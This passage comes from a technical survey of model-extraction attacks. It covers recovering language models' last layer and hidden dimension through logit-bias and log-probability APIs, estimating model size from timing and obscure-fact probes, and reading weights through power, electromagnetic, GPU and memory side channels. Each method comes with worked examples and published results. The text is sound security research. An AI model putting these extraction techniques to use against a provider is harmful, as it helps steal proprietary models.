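| Lin and colleagues | Several small layers | Synthetic | Final vectors for all tokens |

The biggest difficulty in attacking a deployed model is that the attacker cannot choose the input vectors freely. These attacks use zero vectors, extremely small vectors, and pairs x and −x, but a customer of a language model sends text, and the model looks up one fixed vector for each token. Generally, no token's vector is the negative of another's, and the customer cannot shift a vector by a thousandth. Even the first block receives only combinations from this fixed list, usually with information about each token's position, which Zheng and colleagues' block does not use. Later blocks receive the outputs of earlier ones.

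Observing a block's output is almost as large a problem. A service returns text or, at most, scores for some tokens, and only after every remaining block has processed that output. Shi and Fu write that working out a layer's responses from a model's final outputs "remains unsolved". Through real services, attackers have reached only the last layer, whose output is close to what the customer sees.

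It is also unclear how well the full-block attack would work on trained weights. Zheng and colleagues used random weights, which are unlikely to produce two nearly identical neurons or a neuron that almost never switches. Both problems slowed or blocked attacks on trained ReLU networks. Shi and Fu's results on trained weights are encouraging for the attacker, but they had direct access to a single layer. Zheng and colleagues leave trained language models, position encodings and multiple connected blocks to future work. Their largest block is also small compared with those in the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, which has twelve blocks of about seven million parameters each.

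These obstacles matter less where a system exposes a model's internal vectors. *Curvature Cryptanalysis* gives the example of split inference, in which different machines run different parts of a model. Some private inference protocols also reveal internal activations after shuffling their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that an attacker can undo the shuffling. With about $1 worth of queries, they recovered weights of two small trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. The recovered weights differed from the originals by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻².

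## What language-model APIs reveal about weights and size

Attackers using commercial services have so far recovered only a language model's last layer. In 2024, two groups independently published a way to recover it through a service's ordinary programming interface (API), and one group used it on OpenAI's commercial models. Providers then restricted their APIs, but researchers can still estimate a model's size through them.

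### Why the outputs give away the hidden dimension

After its last block, a language model has a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. It multiplies h by a matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W·h

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. W has one row per token and d columns, with far more rows than columns. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension d of 4,096, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns.

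A toy model has five tokens, two hidden dimensions, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, −5 |

The logits for prompt C are twice those for prompt B minus those for prompt A. The logits for every further prompt are also a linear combination of those for A and B, so an attacker can find the hidden dimension, 2, by counting the linearly independent lists of logits.

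Real outputs contain rounding errors, which make every list slightly linearly independent of the others. The attacker therefore computes singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the three lists above, they are 15.1, 4.0 and 0. Errors of about 0.01 in each logit would raise the last value to roughly 0.02, about 200 times smaller than the second. The hidden dimension is the number of values before the sharp drop.

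The same lists also give most of the information in W. The logits for A and B, written side by side as columns, form a 5 × 2 matrix equal to W·G, where the columns of G are the secret hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker can't separate W from G, because weights W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. For LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries, while G, which remains undetermined, has about 17 million, or 13% as many.

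Carlini, Paleka and colleagues prove in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable in a transformer. Normalisation layers reduce it to rotations and reflections of the hidden vector, which would halve the number of unknowns in G, but the researchers have no efficient way to use this restriction. They first tested the attack on open models, where they could check the answers. To measure the error in W, they chose the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one.

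| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Typical error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Randomly initialised weights would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻². The result for GPT-2 Small is not really a mistake, because at the model's default precision its hidden vectors vary in only 757 of their 768 directions. The other eleven show up only in 64-bit arithmetic.

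### Rebuilding the logits from a restricted API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias option let customers add any number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens.

An attacker can combine these two features to rebuild the full list. For prompt A in the toy model, the likeliest token is the third, with a logit of 3. Suppose the attacker adds 10 to the fourth token's logit, which is 0. The service returns log-probabilities for both tokens, and the fourth token's is 7 higher. Softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both logits, so the difference between the logits is also 7. Subtracting the bias of 10 shows that the fourth token's original logit is 3 below the third token's.

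If each query returns five scores, one for the reference token and four for biased tokens, an attacker needs 25,000 queries per prompt to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The attacker learns every logit relative to the reference token. The overall level remains unknown, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues also showed that a much tighter API would leak the logits. Suppose the service returns only the likeliest token's log-probability, and the only bias it allows is −1. Let y be that log-probability without any bias, and y′ its value after a bias of −1 on some other token with probability p. If N is the sum of e^z over all tokens, then y = z_top − ln N. The bias divides the other token's share of the sum, pN, by e. The new sum is

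N′ = N·(1 + (1/e − 1)p).

The likeliest token's own logit has not changed, so y − y′ = ln N′ − ln N = ln(1 + (1/e − 1)p), and therefore

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

For example, if the most likely token has probability 0.5 and the other token has probability 0.01, then y = −0.693147 without the bias and y′ = −0.686806 with it, a rise of 0.006341. Then exp(−0.006341) − 1 = −0.006321, and dividing by 1/e − 1 = −0.632121 gives 0.01, the other token's probability. For a token with probability 10⁻⁶, the shift is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so this method is sensitive to rounding.

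Even if the API doesn't return log-probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. Adjusting the biases of many tokens at once makes this search much faster.

| What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
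| One log-probability, with a bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Only the chosen token | 18.0 | 3.7 |

### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models available in January 2024 and recovered each model's hidden dimension. OpenAI confirmed that all five values were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
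|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ after alignment. For the other three models, they recovered only the hidden dimension, to protect the weights. OpenAI asked them not to publish the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

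According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they found the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both made it harder to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was never vulnerable, because it did not offer logit bias.

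A provider could also disguise the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's hidden dimension look like 1,024 instead of 768 by adding columns to W and random noise to the hidden vector. They chose the sizes of these additions so that the model's predictions barely changed.

### The case for letting outsiders look

The second group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, had no special arrangement with OpenAI. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found a sharp drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They think the true hidden dimension is probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and about 500 corrupted outputs would account for the excess. Corruption was plausible, since the API gave different answers to identical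 queries. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo does too. The guess would be too low if the model were a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token and tends to have many more parameters for its width.

Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs a model can produce its image, and argue that customers can use it to hold providers to account. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so an output that breaks this rule must come from a different model. In tests on Pythia 70M, the image distinguished even neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run. A customer who monitors both the image and the logits for a fixed prompt can tell different kinds of update apart.

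| Logits | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's model as its own, though the company could evade the check with a little fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers don't need to change their APIs, because knowing the hidden dimension gives a competitor little help. They see the main harm as making full outputs cheaper to collect. Once an attacker knows the image, d logits determine all the others, just as the first two do in the toy model. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this would cut the cost of each output by a factor of about 25.

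The image is poor proof of origin, though, because anyone who has computed it can make up outputs that fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a stricter test. Normalisation gives hidden vectors a nearly fixed length, so they lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. An ellipse in d dimensions has about d²/2 coefficients, and obtaining each output needed to fit them takes on the order of d queries. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) therefore puts the best known method for finding the ellipse at about d³ queries, or 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 4,096. It also notes that faking a single output might not require finding the ellipse, which remains an open question.

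### What APIs expose now

OpenAI still offers both log-probabilities and logit bias for some models. According to Finlayson and colleagues, its fix was to return log-probabilities calculated before the bias is applied. The bias still affects which token the model picks, so the slower search remains possible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes such a search on OpenAI's API more than a year after the fix. Finding only the hidden dimension, d, takes logits for slightly more than d tokens on each of slightly more than d prompts. At 3.7 queries per logit, that is about 62 million queries for d = 4,096.

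In 2026, OpenAI still had a help page on logit bias, with the same range of −100 to 100, and OpenAI's *Create a model response* listed log-probabilities as an optional output. But support depends on the model, as OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes, and users on the company's developer forum have worked out some of the details:

- GPT-4.1 nano returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token, according to a working request in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*
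- Reasoning models generally refuse, with the error message that *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities if the customer turns reasoning off, as a user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2*.
- The model gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not requests for log-probabilities, in one user's test in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

Logit bias alone can reveal the overall level of the logits, which cannot be recovered from probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, exploit the fact that computers store large numbers less finely than small ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, including 32. Suppose two tokens have logits of either (30, 28) or (29.875, 27.875), which give identical probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and slightly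 more than 4 to the second, so the second sum should be larger by about 0.0000014. In the first case, both sums round to exactly 32, and the service's tie-breaking rule can pick the first token. In the second case, the sums stay below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the difference, and the second token wins.

A sequence of at most 52 such queries recovers two logits exactly if the attacker knows roughly what range they lie in. In tests with three common serving programs, an adaptive version worked on all 128 inputs for a small Qwen model. The researchers also recovered the complete 512 × 64 last layer of a small trained model, up to an invertible matrix, from chosen tokens alone. Subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias removed the leak in their tests.

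### Size from single log-probabilities and response times

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial services no longer allow logit bias and now return a log-probability only for the generated token. Their attack, NightVision, estimates a model's size under these limits.

Without logit bias, the attacker has to wait for each token to come up by chance. NightVision uses prompts that make the next token very unpredictable, such as jumbles of emoji, Braille and characters from different scripts. It submits up to 20,000 prompts, samples each one up to a million times, and records each token that appears with its log-probability. It then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. The singular values of the resulting complete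 table of log-probabilities drop near the hidden dimension d, as long as the table has more than d tokens and more than d prompts.

To estimate depth, NightVision sends long prompts and asks for very short answers, so that most of the response time goes on reading the prompt. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, the time is approximately

T = β·L·ℓ²·d + α.

The attacker finds α and β by timing open models, then solves for L. The parameter count follows from d and L if the target has the usual proportions. In a model shaped like Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 13d² parameters. With d = 4,096 and 32 layers, this comes to 7.0 billion, and the input and output token matrices add about 1.05 billion.

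Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters.

| Quantity | Average relative error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 23% | All 32 |
| Hidden dimension | 9% | Mixture-of-experts models |
| Depth and parameter count | Up to about 53% | 3 billion parameters or more |

NightVision's estimate of the hidden dimension was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The errors reported for depth and parameter count apply when the attacker already has an accurate hidden dimension. With NightVision's own estimate instead, the average error in the parameter count rose to about 65%. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%.

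The attack needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for models with billions of parameters, 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini and colleagues' method. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000. About 8 × 10¹¹ tokens were still too few for Llama 3.1 8B, where the singular values levelled off well before the true dimension of 4,096. The timing step needs only 10 million tokens, but the target must run on hardware and software similar to those used for the attacker's reference models, which may not be true of a commercial service.

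### Size from obscure facts

Researchers can estimate a model's size from its text output alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from evidence that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but a model can't deduce the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store that fact. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest require the model to name the research field of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations, along with a paper, colleague or institution as proof.

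Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
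| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.9 trillion | 0.3–2.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The ranges are wide because small differences in score correspond to large differences in size. When Li held out each open model in turn, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, but some errors were much larger. The method put a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because only two of the open models used for calibration are that large.

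Refusals also lower the estimates, because the scoring doesn't distinguish a refusal from missing knowledge. Li attributes the apparent shrinkage from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 to more frequent refusals, and treats the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds. For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates better with the total number of parameters than with the number used for each token.

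### What the top scores leave undetermined

Some services return the K highest scores and hide the rest. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate exactly how much this hides for a single prompt. The attacker knows only that no hidden logit is higher than the lowest visible one, τ. If V is the number of tokens and Z is the sum of e^z over the visible ones, the hidden tokens' total probability can be anything from zero to

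U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ).

For prompt A in the toy model, the top two logits are 3 and 2, so Z = 27.5 and U = 22.2/49.6, or 45%. If the service returns log-probabilities instead of raw logits, the attacker can add up the visible probabilities and learn that the hidden tokens' probabilities total exactly 19%, but not how that total is divided among them.

Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a small Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. With the top 20 scores visible, U averaged 0.908 for raw logits, and the hidden probability averaged 0.176 for log-probabilities. These limits apply to one prompt at a time. NightVision avoids them by combining thousands of prompts, but it recovers only the model's dimensions. Even an attacker who knew the image couldn't fill in a single output from 20 scores, because that would take d scores, which is far more than 20.

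Hiding scores does much less to protect a model's abilities. Nie and colleagues trained the Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to transfer the gain to a copy of the original model by distillation. Training the copy on the top scores transferred 12% of the gain, and training it on all the logits transferred 56%. Training it on the improved model's written solutions, which any customer can collect, transferred 96%.

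### Why the attack stops at the last layer

W is a small part of most large models, about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B. Recovering the layer before it would require a different method, because counting dimensions works only when the map from a short vector to a much longer one is purely linear, as W is. Earlier layers have activations and normalisation between their matrices, and the outputs of a nonlinear function don't combine the way its inputs do. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The blog post on the attack states that even one nonlinearity would break the method, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers.

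An attacker who has recovered W·G can then solve for the final hidden vector of any prompt whose logits they can rebuild, though in coordinates transformed by the unknown G. This gets them closer to the block outputs needed for the attacks on complete transformer blocks. But those attacks also require the attacker to choose input vectors freely, which an API customer can't do.

Carlini and colleagues suggest one way to remove the scrambling. Companies often store large models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, so very few of the possible matrices W·G, perhaps only the true W, would consist entirely of permitted values. Finding W this way is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

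## Reading weights from power, radiation, timing and memory

A chip that runs a neural network has to load the network's weights, and the chip's power draw and radiation vary slightly with the numbers it handles. An attacker who can measure these variations can recover the weights one at a time, without working backwards from the scores that the whole network outputs. Most of these attacks require physical access to the device, but anyone who buys a camera, car or drone with a built-in model has that access.

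### Why power draw depends on the data

Chips store and move numbers as bits, and switching a bit takes energy. Many microcontrollers set every wire of their data bus to 0 before each transfer. Sending the number 7 (binary 0111) then switches three wires, while sending 8 (binary 1000) switches only one, so the energy rises with the number of 1s (the Hamming weight). When a chip overwrites a stored number, the energy depends instead on how many bits differ between the old and new values (the Hamming distance). Replacing 7 with 8 changes all four bits. The changing current also produces electromagnetic radiation, which a small probe can pick up. Researchers call a recording of the chip's power use or radiation during one computation a trace.

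### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Correlation analysis began as a way to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards. To use it on a neural network, the attacker feeds in known inputs, guesses a weight and predicts how many 1s each product of weight and input contains in binary. If the guess is right, the predictions should rise and fall with the measured power.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 5, 7 and 11, and the attacker compares two guesses.

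| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 11 | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power (arbitrary units) | 5.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 | – |
| Products for a weight of 3, in binary | 11 | 1111 | 10101 | 100001 | – |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.995 |
| Products for a weight of 5, in binary | 101 | 11001 | 100011 | 110111 | – |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.28 |

The attacker keeps the guess of 3. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit takes. Real traces are much noisier than this, and the attacker needs hundreds to millions of them.

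A guess of 6 gives the same four counts as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end. This ambiguity usually disappears after the first weight, because the chip adds each product to a running sum. If the sum is already 1, a weight of 3 gives counts of 1, 1, 3 and 2, while a weight of 6 gives 3, 5, 4 and 3.

Once the attacker knows one weight, they can calculate the running sum that includes it and move on to the next weight. For ten 16-bit weights, this takes 10 × 65,536 guesses, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ for guessing all ten together.

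Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used this method on two microcontrollers in *CSI Neural Network* (2018). They opened the package of an 8-bit ATmega328P, placed a probe close to the chip, and recovered weights to within about 0.01 from about 1,000 traces per case. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error that small makes little difference to a neural network, though it would make a cipher key useless. A faster 32-bit chip, the ARM Cortex-M3, required about twice as many measurements. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons.

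They also worked out the architecture from the traces. Multiplications and activations look different there, so they could count the neurons by eye. They identified each activation function by its running time, which was about 6 microseconds for ReLU, 185 for tanh, 189 for the sigmoid and 814 for softmax. Tanh and the sigmoid take similar times on average, but their times vary with the input in different ways. To find where a layer ended, they tried to recover a neuron's weights under two assumptions, first that it belonged to the current layer and then that it belonged to the next. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.

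### What each kind of access reveals

Recovering an architecture takes much coarser measurements than recovering weights, because each kind of operation leaves a recognisable pattern whatever numbers it uses. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU). The signal drops when the GPU pauses briefly between steps, which shows where each step ends. The researchers trained classifiers on recordings from their own GPU to identify each step and estimate its size, then adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The attack needs one batch of queries and can recover the structure of networks as deep as ResNet-101, a standard image classifier with 101 layers. It can't recover weights, because the signal doesn't depend on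 their values.

| Access | What the attacker measures | What researchers have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Opened device | Radiation beside the chip or its power circuit | Architecture and weights |
| Power cable | Magnetic field | Architecture |
| Same room | Radio signal from up to a metre away | Likely values of single weights, with others known |
| Program on the same machine | Use of shared cache and memory | Architecture |
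| Program on the same machine | Memory errors that it causes | Some of the bits of the weights |
| Network connection | Response times, as in NightVision | Rough estimates of depth |

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine needs no probe. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe how such a program can learn what another is doing from changes in the cache, a small, fast memory that both use. Software can also read the power use of some chips. These readings can be enough to identify a network's architecture, but according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, they may be too coarse to reveal the weights.

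Memory traffic can reveal weights in special cases. Batina and colleagues describe an attack by Hua and colleagues on accelerators that save memory by skipping zeros. ReLU produces many zeros, so the amount of traffic shows how many neurons have nonzero outputs, and an attacker can look for the inputs at which that number changes.

### Graphics processors

GPUs are harder to attack than microcontrollers because they carry out many multiplications at once, and the others add noise to the signal from the one the attacker wants. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU. They attacked two small Nvidia computers built for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heatsinks and placed a probe between capacitors close to the chip.

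The attacker first needs an identical device that they control. The researchers disassembled the GPU's program on such a device to find the order in which the program adds the products. To find when a weight affected the signal, they compared traces in which that weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied at random. On the Jetson Nano, collecting traces from the target took ten days. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, so a million weights would take one machine about 11 years, but an attacker could split the work among many machines.

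In 8-bit arithmetic, the hardware usually adds four products at a time, so an attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives 2³² combinations. In the first layer, they can avoid this by setting three of every four inputs to zero, but it is not clear that anyone can control the inputs to deeper layers this precisely. The researchers therefore stopped after the first layer on the Orin Nano.

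*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) exploited the GPU's parallelism by attacking its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models. A single Tensor Core instruction can multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs. The researchers predicted the total number of bit changes across all 16 results, which matches the measured signal better than a prediction for one result. They also combined measurements from different moments at which the chip used the same weight, which they call a higher-order attack. With three moments combined, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

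They then used an antenna a metre away, behind glass, to measure a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, as it ran Meta's language model Llama 3.2 1B. The card's clock emits a radio signal at 2,565 MHz, and its strength varies slightly with the data being processed. The researchers assumed that they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In tests on three matrices, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

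| Experiment | Device | Network | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | ATmega328P | Small fully connected networks | About 1,000 per case | Weights to about 0.01 |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet image classifier, 16-bit | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet, 8-bit | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters in one layer |
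| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer network, 8-bit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 weights of one layer |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, antenna at 1 metre | Llama 3.2 1B | 2 million | Correct value in the top 12 of 5,106 for three weights |

The RTX 4090 result shows that information about the weights reaches an antenna a metre away. But an attacker who must know seven weights to learn an eighth can't extract a model, and the researchers say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical. They point out that an attacker may not need every weight, because many developers adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of extra weights, and only those are secret. The experiment, however, targeted ordinary base-model weights.

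### Why weights are harder to extract than cipher keys

All the GPU attacks above stopped after one or two layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, from November 2026, argues that deeper layers are hard to recover for reasons that better equipment would not remove. Three of its authors, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

The researchers simulated an attacker who sees the exact number of 1s or of changed bits, without noise. This attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a full key of AES, a standard cipher. But for a trained eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with about 550,000 weights, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

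Rounding causes part of the difficulty. A small change to a weight changes a sum only slightly, and rounding can erase the difference, whereas a small change to a cipher's key changes many bits of the result. For example, 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't distinguish weights that give these two products. In the simulation, the correct weight and its closest 16-bit neighbour gave the same product for about a quarter of inputs. They gave the same running sum about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost always for weights towards the end of long sums.

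Deeper layers also receive less varied data, because a classifier discards details that don't help it choose a class and ReLU turns many values into zeros. Correlation analysis needs varied inputs, and a weight whose input is always zero never affects the trace. Feeding the network photographs instead of the random inputs used in earlier attacks kept the data in deeper layers more varied and let attackers recover more weights.

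ReLU causes another ambiguity, over a weight's sign, because its outputs are never negative. Multiplying a ReLU output by 3 or by −3 gives results that differ only in the sign bit, so the predictions for both weights rise and fall together. The researchers could usually correct a wrong sign by checking which sign fitted the next layer's traces. For the last layer, they used a few labelled images per class instead.

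An approximate copy is much easier to obtain than an exact one, because rounding and ReLU also erase many of the attacker's errors. The table shows how many noise-free traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

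Depth affects the difficulty of recovery more than size does. In VGG-11, recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The attack on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. Partial recovery is still somewhat useful, because an attacker can keep the recovered early layers and train the rest on fewer labelled images than a complete copy would need.

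With realistic noise, the simulated attack failed much earlier. The researchers set the noise level by reproducing *BarraCUDA*'s conditions, including randomly chosen weights and perfect knowledge of all earlier values.

| Simulated attack on EfficientNet with 12.24 million traces | First layer recovered exactly | Second layer recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, earlier values known | 85.8% | 76.4% |
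| Trained weights, attacker's own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.7% |

These results limit what one can conclude from the successful attacks, though they don't contradict them. Batina and colleagues attacked shallow networks and only had to find weights to within 0.01. *BarraCUDA* predicts that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first two, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The simulation gives good reason to doubt this for trained networks. It is less relevant to *Kraken*'s near-field attack, which recovered 8-bit integer weights, because adding integers causes no rounding unless the sum overflows. The simulation didn't cover integer arithmetic, although less varied data would presumably be a problem there too.

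### Combining a trace with algebra

An attacker can also use the trace to learn only whether a neuron is on or off, then calculate the weights with algebra. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues did this on a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

A neuron's state is much easier to see than its weights. The microcontroller's software computes ReLU in constant time so that timing doesn't reveal the result. It copies the input's sign bit into all 32 positions of a mask, then uses the mask to keep or erase the input. The mask is either 32 zeros or 32 ones, the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. The researchers sorted traces into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm, so they didn't need an identical device to practise on.

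This gives the attacker critical points without any scores. Take the first neuron of the earlier two-neuron example, ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1). Along the line x₂ = 0, its state changes between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 0, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to (−1/3, 0). Along x₂ = 1, the same search finds (0, 1). The neuron's weighted sum is zero at both points:

−w₁/3 + b = 0

w₂ + b = 0

Setting b = 1 gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the correct row up to scale and sign.

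Watching each neuron directly avoids several problems of the query attacks. The attacker knows which neuron each critical point belongs to, so doesn't have to sort the points by neuron. Signs are also easier to recover. All neurons run the same ReLU code, so traces in the same group indicate the same state, and the attacker only has to determine once per layer which group is "on". The wrong choice makes the next layer's equations inconsistent. The method also handles pooling layers, and it treats neurons that are always on as linear functions, much as Ito and colleagues do.

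The last layer has no ReLU to observe, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it on the network's labels.

| Network | Parameters | Same label as the original | Fooling images that also worked on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1,721,802 | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1, CIFAR-10 | 5,234 | 88.4% | 95.8% |

The final column covers images that the researchers altered to make the copy misclassify them. The high rates mean the copies were good enough for planning attacks on the originals.

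Measuring a network of this size would take a long time. Each neuron needs about as many critical points as it has inputs. The larger network's first layer has 512 neurons with 3,072 inputs each, so it needs about 1.6 million critical points, each requiring a series of measurements. Using 10,000 traces, the researchers tested 12 neurons to see how well traces reveal a neuron's state. They also added a signal to mark when the ReLU code was running. A GPU processes many neurons at once, which would make it harder to read the state of any one.

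### Leaking bits through memory errors

*DeepSteal* (2021) describes an attack that reads weights from a computer's main memory, or DRAM, which stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in the rows beside it, an effect called rowhammer. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits next to it, so an attacker can place easily flipped bits of their own beside the victim's data and infer the victim's bits by checking which of their own flip.

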